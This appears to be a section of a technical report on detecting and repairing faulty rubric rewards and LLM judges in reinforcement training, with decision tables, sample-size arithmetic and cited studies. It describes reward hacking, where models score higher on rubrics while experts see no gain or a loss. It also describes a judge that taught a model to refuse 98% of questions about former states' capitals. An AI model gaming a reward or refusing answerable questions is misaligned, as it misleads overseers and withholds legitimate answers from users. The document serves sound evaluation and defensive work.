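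### Four possible results

After a gold check, a developer will find that the experts' scores rose with the judge's, stayed flat, fell, or changed too little to interpret. The developer should compare the new version's scores with those of both the best earlier version and the untrained model.

| Result | Likely causes | Next step | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge up, experts up | Real improvement, perhaps with new faults | Read the experts' complaints and see whether their gains are slowing | Continue |
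| Judge up, experts flat | Wrong credit, missing criteria, or easy criteria that outweigh important ones | Have experts mark the same work with the training rubric | Replace the judge or repair the rubric before training further |
| Judge up, experts down | The same faults at a later stage, or a change in tasks, tools or graders | Rule out such a change, then grade checkpoints in between | Return to the best checkpoint and fix the reward |
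| Too noisy to tell | Too few comparisons, or versions of similar quality | Work out whether more grading could change the decision | Keep training and save checkpoints, but don't release on this evidence |

The experts' complaints still matter when both scores rise. In Goel and colleagues' case, it would be reasonable to continue, but the experts' doubts about feasibility suggest giving more weight to cost and effort in the next run. If the experts had preferred the trained model only for its layout, it would be worth running a small test with planted errors before continuing.

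Establishing a flat result takes many comparisons. Suppose the work really hasn't changed, and the developer wants to rule out a change of five points in either direction. To have an 80% chance that the whole 95% interval falls between 45% and 55%, the developer needs about 1,050 direct comparisons, which cost about $90,000 at $86 each. Ruling out a ten-point change takes about 260 comparisons and $23,000. A check with 200 comparisons has a margin of about ±7 points, so it can't rule out a five-point change whatever the result. Many results that look flat therefore belong in the last row of the table.

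### Finding out whether the judge or the rubric is at fault

Replacing the judge won't help if the rubric is at fault, so the developer needs to separate the two. After ranking the deliverables, experts can mark the same work with the training rubric. Suppose the judge's average mark for lease memos rises from 0.50 to 0.70, while lawyers who compare the old and new memos see no improvement:

| Lawyers' marks with the same rubric | Change | Main fault |
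|---|---|---|
| 0.48 to 0.52 | +0.04 | The judge, which accounts for 0.16 of its 0.20 gain |
| 0.48 to 0.66 | +0.18 | The rubric, because the memos meet more criteria without being better |

About 50 memos from each version should be enough to distinguish these cases. If the gap between the judge's mark and a lawyer's has a standard deviation of 0.2 across memos, the change in that gap between versions has a margin of error of about ±0.08.

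A cheaper way to find a faulty judge is to delete the content that a criterion requires and check whether the judge still gives credit for it, as Fan and Yoon did. They show that correcting one wrong award can reverse the sign of an answer's advantage, so training discourages an answer it would otherwise have encouraged. A few bad criteria can therefore affect training more than their weights suggest.

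When a rubric is faulty, the most useful cases to read are those where the rubric favors the new work but an overall reading favors the old. On HealthBench prompts, Mahmoud and colleagues' panel of models produced 237 such cases in 718 comparisons, and 61 of the reverse kind.

### Repairing the rubric

Experts can improve a rubric by correcting its criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) found that training on rubrics edited by physicians gave better results than training on the model-written drafts, and attributed this to clearer criteria and fewer wrong ones.

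The developer can also keep the criteria and change how it scores them. *ConRub-Med* (2026) compared ordinary met-or-not-met scoring with a version that deducts points for incorrect content. Ordinary scoring produced a higher training reward (0.78 to 0.80, compared with 0.75) but a lower average on medical tests (49.3, compared with 51.5). A lower training reward is therefore no reason to undo a repair. The old and new rewards are on different scales, so the developer has to score the starting model again with the new reward before calculating a gap.

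*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives credit only for complete groups of criteria, and goes further by cancelling a group's credit if the answer commits a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, the small medical model's ordinary rubric score rose, and it scored 36.8 on physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. That gain recovered only about 38% of what ordinary rubric training had lost.

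That experiment also suggests a way to test a repaired reward before training on it. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk medical test to an answer, the ordinary reward changed by only 0.3 points, less than it did for a harmless paraphrase. The same edit lowered the repaired reward by 5.8 points. For lease memos, a lawyer could add a generic warning, delete the main recommendation and insert a wrong notice period. If the last two edits barely change the reward, the repair isn't finished.

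### Replacing the judge and going back

A new judge should at least refuse credit where experts have refused it, but it doesn't necessarily need to know more than the old one. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in 814 runs to answer factual questions or admit that they didn't know. A grader's superior knowledge led to only about one more corrected answer per hundred new questions. Rewarding whichever answer the untrained model gave most often, with no judge, worked as well as training with the answer key. Memos can't be checked for matching answers, but the results suggest that a judge's consistent mistakes matter more than the facts it knows.

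Those mistakes can spread to new tasks. In one case, a judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. The model then refused to answer 98% of new questions about such capitals. Overall accuracy and refusal rates didn't reveal the problem because the category was small. A similar judge of legal work might teach a model never to take a position on guarantors, and a win rate averaged over all memos could hide this. Breaking results down by topic and reading a few memos from each would help detect it.

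For this reason, a developer who replaces the judge should usually also return to a checkpoint from before the problem began. Otherwise, the model may keep habits the old judge rewarded for some time. These habits may not be permanent, since Yue and Vance's model still got 94% of the capitals right when it wasn't allowed to say that it didn't know. If the earlier checkpoint is very old, the developer could do a short training run with the new judge from both the earlier and the current checkpoint, and have experts compare the results.

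In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model restored the score on physicians' criteria only once the model had stopped learning. The penalty was therefore no substitute for fixing the reward, since the developer might as well have kept the earlier checkpoint.

### When the result is unclear

More grading makes sense only if it could change what the developer does. If the new version is also cheaper to run, and the developer would release it whether its win rate was 48% or 55%, another 200 comparisons would be a waste. If a loss of five points would stop the release, those comparisons may be worth the $17,000.

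If the developer adds comparisons, testing at the 5% level after 200 and again after all 400 produces a false alarm about 8% of the time. Using a 2.9% level for each test lowers this rate to 5%.

The default should depend on how easily the developer can reverse its decision. Weak evidence is enough to continue training, but a release is harder to reverse. GPT-4o reached a great many people before OpenAI withdrew it.

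### Why repairs use up the check

Experts' verdicts are the best guide to repairing a reward, but using them this way makes the same tasks less useful for the next check. Suppose lawyers find that the rubrics for 60 of 200 tasks omit an important criterion. The developer adds the missing criteria and changes the instructions for writing rubrics. The new instructions prevent half of such omissions on other tasks. The share of faulty rubrics falls from 30% to zero on the 200 tasks, but only to 15% on new ones. The judge and the lawyers will now agree much better on these tasks than on the work that clients bring.

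The effect is strongest when experts' preferences become the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a reward model for counseling conversations on clinical psychologists' preferences, so they needed an outside benchmark to detect hacking.

Some uses do less damage than others. A decision to continue or stop passes on very little about the tasks. Choosing the best of ten checkpoints passes on more, and rewriting a rubric in response to detailed comments passes on the most. It therefore makes sense to divide the tasks at random into three sets before training starts:

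- **Repair tasks.** The training team can read the deliverables, the verdicts and the experts' comments, and change the reward as it likes.
- **Monitoring tasks.** The team learns only the win rates, and uses them to decide whether to continue, stop or go back.
- **Final tasks.** Experts grade these once, after the developer has chosen the version it wants to release.

With 600 tasks, each of the three sets could have 200, enough to detect a 60% win rate in a direct comparison. Tasks that share a client file or a writer should go into the same set, because a repair prompted by one will probably improve results on the others. Goel and colleagues used their experts only for a single comparison at the end of the project, so those experts' verdicts could not have influenced any earlier decision.

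The developer should also hold some graders in reserve. If the same 20 lawyers comment on every draft of the rubric, the reward will reflect their tastes, and their final verdict will be more favorable than a new group's. Using new graders for the final set would avoid this, as long as each of them compares both versions.

The final set also shows how far the developer can still trust the other checks. If the new version wins 65% of comparisons on the monitoring tasks but only 55% on the final ones, the ten-point difference is about twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that repeated decisions based on the monitoring tasks have fitted the model to them. The developer can then use the final tasks as repair tasks in the next run, but needs to write 200 new ones to replace them.
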